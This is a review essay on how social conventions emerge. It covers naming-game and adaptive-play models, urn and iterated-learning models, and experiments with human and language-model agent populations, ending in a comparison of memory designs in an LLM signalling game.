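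*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether a committed minority could overturn a name that people had settled on. The researchers placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30, paid 10 cents for a match and deducted 10 cents for a mismatch. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates all began entering a different one.

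In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the population, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and the new name spread to at least 72% of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

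This tipping point is well above the 9.8% in the model that Xie and colleagues used. In Centola and colleagues' model, an agent uses the word it has heard most often in its last M encounters as a hearer, instead of picking at random from a list. They estimated from players' choices that M was about 12, which gives a threshold of 24.2% in large groups. With a memory of four encounters the threshold is just above 10%, and with 100 it is about 40%.

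Longer private memory makes a convention harder to overturn. In the minimal game, an agent that succeeds once with a word forgets all the others it has heard. An agent that remembers 12 encounters keeps using the old word until the new one is more common among those 12.

It isn't clear which rule describes people better. The minimal game was consistent with 95% of players' choices in the 2015 experiment, while the later model correctly predicted about 80% in the 2018 one. But the minimal game's test was easier, because any word still on a player's list counted as consistent, whereas the later model had to predict one word. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their ten groups show a sharp change between 21% and 25% under one set of payments and rules.

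### What the lists do

In the minimal game, each agent uses a private list to retain words from one encounter to the next. The hearer also needs its list to recognise a word, and an encounter cannot succeed without that recognition. Centola and Baronchelli report that every variant of the model they reviewed relies on memory and requires both agents to have encountered a word before they can succeed with it.

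However, agents can reach agreement with very little memory. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) describes a version that limits the length of each list, so a new word pushes out the oldest one when the list is full. A limit can slow agreement. If the limit is one word, the hearer adopts whatever it hears, which turns the game into what physicists call the voter model. No agent can then have both A and B, so the process that made a lead grow stops. A finite group still reaches agreement, but only through random drift, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to N instead of √N.

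If agents empty their lists after every encounter, the process stops working. Each speaker has to invent a word, and no hearer can recognise it, so every encounter fails, however many came before it.

Adding a shared store does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Consensus Dynamics in a non-deterministic Naming Game with Shared Memory*, da Silva Filho, Brust and Ribeiro (2009) gave 100 agents a common store of 1 to 500 words that they could read but not change. A speaker with an empty list either took a word from the store or invented one. Every simulated group reached agreement, sometimes on a word that wasn't in the store. When agents consulted the store more than half the time, the winning word always came from it.

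These agents still needed their private lists. Suppose the store holds ten words and agents with no lists always draw from it at random. Any two of them will pick the same word one time in ten, however long the game goes on, because the store doesn't change when they speak. A memoryless version of the game has to keep the words in an external record that changes as the agents speak.

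## Models in which agents learn only from a public record

*The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by the economist Peyton Young, models a game in which each player arrives knowing nothing about earlier rounds, reads some of what others have done, acts once and leaves. The players can settle on a convention even though none of them has played before.

### Adaptive play

Young's process, known as adaptive play, applies to games with two or more roles, such as buyer and seller. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, sets out the steps:

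1. Chance picks one player for each role from a large population.
2. Each player looks at k plays, picked at random from the last m.
3. Each player takes the action that would pay best on average if the others behaved like the people in the sample.
4. The new play joins the record, and the oldest one drops out.

*Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (Aurell and Karreskog, 2020) describes the population as so large that nobody plays twice. It compares the players to house buyers, who may never have bid in exactly the same contest but know how some earlier ones went. Even in a smaller population, a player picked twice would gain nothing from having played before, because the rules don't use players' own histories. Young's players are therefore memoryless agents, and the last m plays are their shared record.

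Agents that read more of a public record are more likely to adopt its majority word. Suppose two players earn something only if they say the same word, and in the last ten plays, people in the other role said "dax" six times and "wug" four times. A player who reads one entry at random and copies it says "dax" with probability 0.60. If the player instead picks the more common word in a random sample, the probability is 0.67 with three entries and 0.74 with five. A player who reads all ten always says "dax".

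In Young's model, a convention is a state in which the same successful play fills the whole record. Every sample then contains only that play, so each player's best reply is to repeat it. Young proved that if nobody makes mistakes and players sample a small enough part of the record, play is certain to eventually reach a convention in any "weakly acyclic" game. In such a game, some series of best replies leads from any starting point to a combination of actions that no player would want to abandon on their own. Word-matching is weakly acyclic because one player only has to switch to the other's word.

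The proof resembles the one for the naming game because, from any record, the samples have some chance of producing a convention within a fixed number of periods. Young also built a game that can fail to settle because its best replies form a twelve-step cycle. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that the theorem covers all but a small fraction of the games with a stable combination of definite actions.

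Bokrantz uses a different game to show why players shouldn't read the whole record. Two people both want to go first. If exactly one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose every pair in the record failed, and each newcomer reads all of it. The two newcomers see the same history from opposite sides, and the √2 rules out ties between the two choices, so they choose the same action and fail too. The same happens to every later pair. Partial samples can end this deadlock because the two players may see different plays. A feed that shows every language agent the same posts could create a similar problem when agents need to divide up tasks, though chance in the model's choice of words might solve it.

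Many papers assume that players sample at most half the record. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, prove that when two players coordinate on one of two options, any incomplete sample is enough for play to converge, even nine plays out of ten.

### What mistakes do

If players sometimes pick an action by mistake, no convention is permanent, because enough mistakes close together can fill a sample with a rival action. Young studied which conventions players follow most of the time as mistakes become very rare.

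Bokrantz explains the answer with two hunters. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. Four mistakes in a sample of ten are therefore enough to make a hunter abandon stag, but it takes seven to make one abandon hare. When mistakes are rare, four together are far more likely than seven. In the long run, the hunters spend nearly all their time hunting hare, whatever they did at first, although both would be better off hunting stag.

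Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant option. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) reports calculations for a coordination game with records and samples of up to four plays. The risk-dominant convention was the only one that persisted in the long run whenever players sampled at least two plays.

How players sample also matters. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which one sample can include the same play several times. A single mistake may then be enough to overturn either convention, so each still prevails some of the time even as mistakes become rare. By the same reasoning, a feed that keeps repeating one unusual post might destabilise a custom that would survive if each post appeared once.

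In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) applies a related model to property in marriage. People respond to what everyone proposed in the previous period, though they sometimes repeat their own last choice. Under sole ownership, the owner gets 5 and the other partner gets 1, while joint ownership gives each of them 3. The worse-off partner does better by proposing joint ownership once more than a quarter of the other side does so. Switching from joint to sole ownership benefits no one until more than three-eighths of the other side proposes sole ownership. Joint ownership prevails over time because it takes more deviations to displace.

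For language agents, this means that unequal options may eventually fail the test of arbitrariness, since every group ends up with the same option. If two words work equally well, mistakes favour neither. Even with unequal options, groups can take a very long time to converge. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. Young also notes that the standard treatment for some medical conditions differs between regions of the United States even though its cost is the same.

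Young uses "norm" for everything from etiquette to moral duty, but the record in adaptive play contains only actions, so the model explains only conventions.

A record can also fade gradually. In Aurell and Karreskog's version, the chance of sampling a play falls by a constant factor with each later play. If the factor is 0.9, a player who samples one play has a 10% chance of drawing the latest, a 9% chance of drawing the one before it, and about a 52% chance of drawing one of the last seven. Aurell and Karreskog prove that, as mistakes become rare, play still concentrates on sets of actions that contain all their own best replies. In a word-matching game, the smallest such sets are the conventions.

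### Reinforcement without reasoning

Unlike Young's players, agents in urn models don't need to know the payoff of each outcome. The simplest such model is Pólya's urn, which contains balls of two colours. Someone takes out a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. In *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987) treat urns as models of growth that depends on its own past, with uses in biology, physics, chemistry and economics.

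Suppose a noticeboard replaces the urn. It shows six uses of "dax" and four of "wug", and each newcomer reads it, adds one word and leaves. If newcomers choose each word in proportion to its count, the chance that the next one adds "dax" is 6/10, or 0.60. If they weight each word by the square of its count, the chance is 36/(36 + 16), or about 0.69. If they use the square root instead, it is 2.45/(2.45 + 2), or about 0.55.

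| Weight given to each word | Chance that "dax" comes next | Expected share of "dax" after that | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its count | 0.60 | 0.600 | The share settles, but it can settle anywhere |
| Its count squared | 0.69 | 0.608 | One word takes over |
| Square root of its count | 0.55 | 0.596 | Both words approach half |

Under the proportional rule, each word's expected share stays constant, but its actual share fluctuates. The fluctuations shrink as the board grows, because each new entry is a smaller part of the whole. If a board starts with six uses of "dax" and four of "wug", "wug" eventually overtakes "dax" permanently on about a quarter of boards. If it starts with one use of each, every final share is equally likely. Independent boards therefore end up with different shares, but neither word replaces the other.

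The squared rule is a version of the ants' choice rule with no constant. It produces a winner because the chance of choosing the less common word shrinks quickly. Suppose "dax" has 100 uses and "wug" has four. The chance that the next newcomer writes "wug" is about 16/100², and it falls with each new use of "dax". Added over all future newcomers, these chances come to only about 0.16, so there is roughly an 85% chance that nobody writes "wug" again. Under the proportional rule, the chance falls only as 4/n, where n is the length of the board. The sum of those chances grows without limit, so somebody always writes "wug" again.

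One formula covers all these cases. Let x be the share of "dax" among n entries, and let f(x) be the response function, the probability that the next newcomer writes "dax". The expected change in the share is:

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

So the share tends to rise where f(x) > x and fall where f(x) < x. It can stay at a point where f(x) = x, but it returns there after a small disturbance only if f(x) > x just to the left of that point and f(x) < x just to the right.

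These long-run results assume that the board keeps every entry. If it keeps only the last m, each new entry always counts for 1/m of the total, so a word's share keeps fluctuating. Under proportional copying, the fluctuations continue until the agents agree on one word by chance, as in the voter model.

### Adding a prior

None of these newcomers prefers a word before reading the board, whereas language models usually do. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measured model of any system. Suppose an agent copies the record in proportion with probability 1 − u. Otherwise it ignores the record and follows its prior, which gives "dax" with probability p. Then:

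f(x) = (1 − u)x + up

f(x) − x = u(p − x)

If u is greater than zero, the second line is zero only when x = p. The share tends to rise when it is below p and fall when it is above, so p is the only resting point. If everyone on the list chooses again at the same time, f(x) is also the expected share in the next round. With u = 0.1, the expected distance from p then shrinks by a tenth each round, falling by 90% after about 22 rounds.

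A board that keeps every entry changes much more slowly. If its first ten entries are all "dax", with p = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the expected share of "dax" is still about 0.82 after 1,000 entries. An observer could easily mistake this for a stable custom, although the share can settle only at an even split.

To have two stable outcomes, f(x) must cross from above x to below it twice. In between, it has to cross from below to above, so at some point it must rise by more than one percentage point for each extra percentage point of x. Proportional copying with a prior never does this, because its slope is 1 − u everywhere. The squared rule can. Replacing x in the first formula with x²/(x² + (1 − x)²) gives these results:

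| Copying rule | u | Prior for "dax" (p) | Stable shares of "dax" | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| Proportional | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | none |
| Squared | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Squared | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.98 | none |

In the fourth row, the agents' prior strongly favours "dax", but a board with about 90% "wug" entries can sustain itself. In the last row, agents consult their prior twice as often, and such a board can no longer sustain itself. A steep response is therefore necessary for two conventions to be possible, but it may not be enough.

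Random drift can make a small group look as if it has a convention. Suppose a record keeps only ten entries, agents copy each word in proportion to its frequency there, and one choice in a thousand follows an even prior instead. The record will be unanimous almost all the time and will occasionally switch from one word to the other. This agreement breaks down in a large enough record. Physicists call copying mixed with independent choice the noisy voter model. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) discusses it among models of fragmentation and the ordinary voter model among models of consensus.

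### Chains of learners

Research on how languages change has produced a similar result about priors. In iterated learning, one learner hears some speech, infers which language it came from and speaks to the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner multiplies its prior probability for each language by the probability of hearing that speech if the language were in use, then rescales the results to add up to one. It picks a language at random according to these posterior probabilities.

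Griffiths and Kalish prove that, after enough learners, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. They first show that if one learner's language is drawn from the prior, the next learner's is too. The speech the next learner hears then has exactly the distribution that learner expects before hearing anything, and sampling a language from the posterior after such speech gives back the prior. They then use the theory of Markov chains, processes in which each step depends only on the one before, to show that the distribution of languages approaches the prior from any starting point.

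In a small example, each learner hears one word from the previous generation. Speakers of one language say "dax" 90% of the time and "wug" 10% of the time, and speakers of the other do the reverse. Learners give the "dax" language a prior probability of 0.8, so they pick it with probability 0.97 after hearing "dax" and 0.31 after hearing "wug". If the first speaker uses the "wug" language, the probability that a learner uses the "dax" language is 0.37 in the next generation, then 0.57, then 0.68. It approaches 0.8 because every learner applies the prior again, and the first speaker affects the chain only once.

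More speech per generation makes each language easier to pass on, so the starting language influences the chain for longer, but it doesn't change how often each language appears in the long run. At any moment some chains will be using "wug". Differences between groups are therefore weak evidence of convention if the groups choose each word about as often as lone agents do.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

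- All learners have the same prior and learn in the same way.
- Each generation has one learner, who hears only the previous one.
- Learners know how a language produces speech, including how often speakers make errors.
- They pick languages in proportion to the posterior and don't simply take the most probable one.
- The chain can get from any language to any other, and it doesn't alternate between them in a fixed cycle.

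Copies of one model satisfy the first assumption fairly well. A feed violates the second because it mixes the words of many authors. When learners hear several speakers, the outcome can depend on more than the prior.

The fourth assumption makes a large difference. If learners in the example always choose the most probable language, they adopt whichever one they hear evidence for, and in the long run each language is used half the time despite the prior of 0.8. If the prior is 0.95, a single "wug" is too little evidence, so every learner chooses the "dax" language. Griffiths and Kalish likewise find that the result for such learners depends on both the prior and the amount of information passed on. A language model that always outputs its most probable word may resemble these learners more than those in the theorem.

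### The music market

Outcomes can diverge widely when a public record is the only link between people, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

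About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each world had about 700 participants, and the group without counts had about 1,400. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, ordered randomly for each person. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

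The group without counts showed which songs people preferred on their own, a measure of their prior. Salganik and colleagues calculated each song's share of all downloads in each world, then averaged the differences over all 28 pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the group without counts into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves.

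In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than these random halves did. Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

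The counts produced these effects even though the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. In the first experiment, each world had about 830 downloads, or around 17 per song.

Comparisons between the two experiments are less certain than comparisons within each. Sorting the list made the counts more noticeable, but it also changed which songs people saw first. Women also made up 36% of visitors in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment had much effect.

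The outcomes were partly arbitrary and depended on the record people saw, so the experiment passes two of the three tests for a convention. The third, persistence, is harder to judge. The measured differences between worlds had become fairly stable by the end, but a board that keeps every entry can take a very long time to return to its prior. We therefore can't tell from the result whether each world had its own stable ranking or was slowly approaching the ranking people preferred when they saw no counts.

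The visitors also had no reason to match one another, and may simply have taken a high count as a sign that a song was worth hearing. They had ordinary human memories, but within the experiment they learned about other people's choices only from the counts.

### A prediction for language models

Researchers can use these models to predict a group's behavior before running it, by showing one memoryless agent many records with different shares of two options and measuring how often it picks each one. If the agent's response is no steeper than proportional and it sometimes follows its prior, a large group should end up near that prior. A steeper response could produce two stable conventions, with early choices deciding between them, unless the prior is too strong. The response function doesn't include private memory, so these models imply that a group can form a convention without it.

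The prediction assumes that agents respond only to how common an option is. In a real feed, they may also respond to the order of posts, who wrote them or the reasons included in them, so researchers need to measure agents' responses using records like the ones the group will use.

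## Language models that play naming games with private memory

In the best-known experiment on conventions among language models, every agent has a history of its own, unlike Young's players, who arrive with none. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a model play a version of the naming game in which both partners choose a word at the same time and try to match.

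### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Most groups had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a pool of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

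The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a larger group. For each of the agent's last five encounters, it lists the agent's letter, its partner's letter and the payoff. It also includes the agent's score and a question about what Player 1 should pick. The program shuffled the pool of letters for every agent at every encounter, so agents couldn't match by simply taking the first one on the list. It also requested the answer before the reason and cut replies off after six tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models chose without first writing out any reasoning.

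Each agent learned about the group only from the partners it met, not from a shared feed, and remembered only its last five encounters.

At first, agents rarely chose the same letter. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. With every model except Llama 2, which was slower, groups had agreed on a letter by population round 15. A population round has as many encounters as there are agents, so this took about 360 encounters, or 30 per agent. Llama 3 groups also agreed with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters in the pool.

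The researchers examined how Llama 3.1 used its memory when the pool contained only Q and M. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if its first encounter was a match, and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if it was a mismatch.

### A preference that lone agents don't show

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all the letters earn the same points. Part of the reason is that a group can simply follow the model's prior. When Llama 3 agents with empty memories could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups always settled on A.

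The results for Q and M are harder to explain because agents with empty memories had no clear preference between them. The researchers sampled 5,000 choices made with empty memory from Llama 3 and 10,000 from each of the other models, then ran 40 groups per model.

| Model | Choices of M with an empty memory | Groups that settled on M | Groups that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
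| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

None of the percentages in the second column differs significantly from an even split. In an extreme case of collective bias, Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q when they had no memory, but M won in all 40 of their groups.

The bias comes from how the model responds to its memory. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played Q while its partner played M, and then M while its partner played Q, it copied its latest partner by playing Q only 45% of the time. With the letters reversed, it copied its latest partner by playing M 85% of the time. Across the most likely histories, the share of agents choosing M was 49% in the second encounter and 56% in the third. Agents then met partners who played M more often and remembered more successes with it, which made them choose M even more often.

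Such a bias can also arise without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without this tuning, using two random six-character strings. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% of the time in the second encounter. Llama 3 groups also showed collective bias with random strings and with two differently worded prompts.

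### Which of these results are conventions?

When Llama 3 groups played with other pairs, X beat Y in all 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in all 40, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. A fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. The F and J groups therefore pass the test of arbitrariness, since the same agents under the same conditions ended up with different letters. Claude's split of 26 to 14 is also consistent with chance, but less so, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

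M's 40 wins look more like an amplified tendency. Every copy of Llama 3 has the same bias in how it responds to its memory, and repeated encounters enlarge a difference too small to see in a single choice. But 40 runs are too few to rule out occasional wins for Q. If Q had a 7% chance of winning each run, it would still lose all 40 about 5% of the time.

Whether M counts as a convention also depends on the definition. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a regularity is a norm only if different groups can reach different regularities from similar starting conditions. An alternative doesn't count if it would be stable once a group was placed in it but no group reaches it by itself. When Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every Llama 3 agent's memory with Q, the group went on using Q. M is therefore a convention for Llama 3 under the looser definition,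 which requires only that another option would have served as well, but not under Anagnou and Salge's. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q switched to M at once, so M isn't a convention for them under either definition.

Anagnou and Salge also require that agents have something at stake and can affect what the others have at stake. The naming game meets this requirement only because the prompt awards and deducts points. It therefore can't show whether language models would maintain a norm without such instructions.

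### Overturning a letter

The researchers also tested how many committed agents it takes to get a group to abandon a letter it had settled on. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with the same letter, either M or Q, then added agents that always played the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
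| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Human groups tipped when about 25% of their members were committed to the alternative, but these models have no common threshold. Claude's groups split most evenly between M and Q, and Claude was the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn. For Llama 2, the committed agents had to be a majority to overturn M.

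The figures for Llama 3 aren't directly comparable with the rest, because its agents remembered only three encounters and the researchers ran each test three times instead of ten. For the other models, the change had to happen within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group of committed agents might have succeeded with more time.

A follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (2026), also gives each agent a private memory of three encounters. Partners aren't told who is committed, so committed agents influence the others only through what the others remember.

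### Did the models already know the ending?

Barrie and Törnberg raise two objections. One is that the program narrows an agent's options to the word that last produced a match, which would make it trivial that agents repeat successful words. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that sticking to an early success can delay agreement across a group because different pairs succeed with different words.

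A later experiment, reported in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), gives a better answer. Its program only adds each encounter to an agent's memory and offers all ten letters every time. In some conditions, partners still ended up matching in more than 99% of encounters, so agreement doesn't depend on narrowing the options.

The other objection is data leakage, the possibility that a model has read about an experiment during training and is reproducing its result. Many of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned recognised the game, identified its best move and predicted that it would end in agreement. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would help, because a model could still recognise the game's structure. They would find a completely new game more convincing, provided researchers had a correct model of how people play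 it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the models weren't following a known script, because a model doing so would stick to a settled word, and committed agents could overturn one. Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned Q with no committed agents present, although it was earning them full points. Models also differ in which words they favour and how strongly, which a shared literature wouldn't explain.

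Llama 3 could not have learned from any earlier experiment that M beats Q, but the argument from committed agents is weaker than it looks. A model that learned in training to copy its partner after a mismatch would also give way to enough committed agents. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that agents have created anything new. Variation between groups is better evidence, because it shows that the outcome depended on what happened in each group.

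Details of the setup, such as the order in which names are listed, can also help agents coordinate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with open-weight models, using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. When all agents saw the names in the same order, conventions formed through the agents' shared prior, with little sign of negotiation. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, groups using seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, while groups using the eighth no longer reached agreement reliably.

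The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of list order, because the shuffled version also replaced unreadable answers with a random name, while the original used the first name on the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared order can't explain their results. A shared order could still matter for memoryless agents, since a feed that shows every agent the same posts in the same order gives copies of a model a similar cue.

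### Longer memories and local groups

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied how much agents remembered and whom they could meet. They placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks, giving each agent three fixed neighbours and a memory of two, five or ten encounters. Each run had 1,600 rounds of one encounter each, with the same payoffs of +100 and −50. They ran every combination of network and memory length 18 times, making 432 runs.

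Four of the networks were "decentralized", with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four were "centralized", with tighter clusters, longer paths or both. Over the last 50 rounds, partners matched at these rates:

| Encounters remembered | Decentralized networks | Centralized networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memories made agents match less often, especially in decentralized networks, and left more letters in use in both kinds of network. An agent with a long memory keeps responding to encounters that no longer reflect what its neighbours do. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network, and the gap was larger with memories of five or ten than with a memory of two. These agents met conflicting letters and, with longer memories, took longer to forget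 them.

When memory increased from two to ten, centralized networks settled faster, after about 190 rounds instead of 926, while decentralized networks settled more slowly, after 615 rounds instead of 419. A network has settled when the number of letters in use stops falling, even if its agents haven't agreed on one letter. The centralized networks with long memories settled quickly because each cluster soon fixed on its own letter. Most partners could then match even though the population had no single convention.

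Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter its partners have used most often in the encounters it remembers. In reinforcement learning, it chooses the letter that has earned it the most on average. Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length, which means that partners' past choices predicted an agent's next choice better than its own earnings did.

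Other models use memory this way too. Given 240 histories taken from the runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. However, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't run whole groups of these models, and small differences in individual choices can change which word a group adopts.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) separates the memory from the model more sharply. The program keeps each agent's list of words. It shows the model the listener's list and the word the listener's partner has just used, and the model answers only yes or no. The model can reject a word that is on the list or accept one that isn't, and both errors are impossible in the minimal naming game. When it accepts a word that isn't on the list, the agent discards its list and adopts the new word. A word can therefore spread to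 an agent that has no memory of it, but only because the program then stores it on that agent's list.

### The same agents in larger groups

Results from a group of 24 agents are weak evidence about a platform with thousands. Running that many models is expensive, so in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured each model's behaviour once and then simulated the groups. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 different memories. They showed each of these memories to a model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. Simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the real models.

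The table is a response function like those in models of public records, except that its input is a private history. Flint and colleagues made a table for each of four language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). They used eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes because language models often have biases about such words.

In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, as with "American" and "Mexican", and created preferences where agents had been neutral, as with "White" and "African". It also reversed some. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the change also depended on the model. Single agents of four models had nearly identical preferences when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents settled on "her",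 while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his".

As groups grew, one word won more often until it won every time. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

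This happens because chance matters less in a large group. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the share that chooses a given word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it differs by about 0.5 points. Early chance can easily outweigh a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories in the small group, but it seldom does in the large one.

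Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with an equation that leaves out chance entirely:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the fraction of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i is in state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term subtracts agents that were in state k before their latest encounter, and the sum adds those that are in state k after it. If every agent starts with an empty memory, the equation has only one solution, so the group always reaches the same outcome.

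For most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word is stable, or both words are stable but a group that starts with empty memories always reaches the favoured one. In the second case, a large group could keep using the other word if something first led it to adopt that word. There are a few exceptions. Large Llama 3.1 groups never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

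The test of arbitrariness can therefore give different results for identical agents. A small group of GPT-4o agents might settle on either "White" or "African", while a large enough group always settles on "African". By Anagnou and Salge's criterion, "African" could then be a norm in the small group but not in the large one. Variation among groups of 24 doesn't show that outcomes would vary among groups of 10,000.

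### Who meets whom

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents with the same measured responses on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one arrangement, any agent could meet any other. In another, each agent had four fixed partners chosen at random. In two more, agents had unequal numbers of partners, and one of these included hubs, which are agents with many more partners than the rest.

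The network rarely changed which word won. Apart from the two difficult pairs for Llama 3.1, 42 combinations of model and word pair reached agreement in every run, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions were both with GPT-4o. In one of them, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs when 1,000 agents could all meet one another, and it always won in larger groups. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

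Two populations of the same agents could thus adopt different words because their networks differ. Groups on the same kind of network would still adopt the same word, so the choice wouldn't be arbitrary. Anyone comparing two platforms should check whether their agents meet in the same way before attributing different customs to historical accident.

Having few partners usually slowed agreement. QwQ groups took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long with four partners per agent as when anyone could meet anyone, and at most 1.8 times as long with 16. But Llama 3.1 groups of 1,000 or more always agreed on "young" or "old" when each agent had four fixed partners, and never did when anyone could meet anyone. This agreement disappeared when the program reshuffled the partners before every encounter, so it depended on lasting relationships, in which partners' private memories come to resemble each other.

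The position of committed agents also mattered. On the network with hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a settled word was 3% if they were hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. With random placement, settled words in GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were easier to overturn on sparse networks than when everyone could meet. Llama 3.1's favoured words were harder to overturn on sparse networks.

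### Notebooks and a public table

Memory can also differ in form. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of memory in a signalling game in which two agents have to invent a code. In each round, the sender sees four of eight possible objects, which differ in colour, shape and size, and learns which one is the target. It sends a short string of symbols, the receiver guesses the target, and both agents then see the right answer. The same two agents, both running GPT-5.4-mini, play 200 rounds. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

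All five designs show each agent the messages, targets and results of its last 20 rounds. One adds nothing else. Three add private notes, kept as a free-form notebook that the agent rewrites each round, a list of slots, or a list of slots with a general note. The fifth adds a public table that the program compiles from successful rounds and that both agents can read but not edit.

With 27 possible messages and three runs per design, the pairs had these success rates in the last 50 rounds:

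| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Public table | 82.7% |
| None | 66.0% |
| Private notebook | 65.3% |
| Private list of slots | 52.7% |
| Private list and general note | 46.0% |
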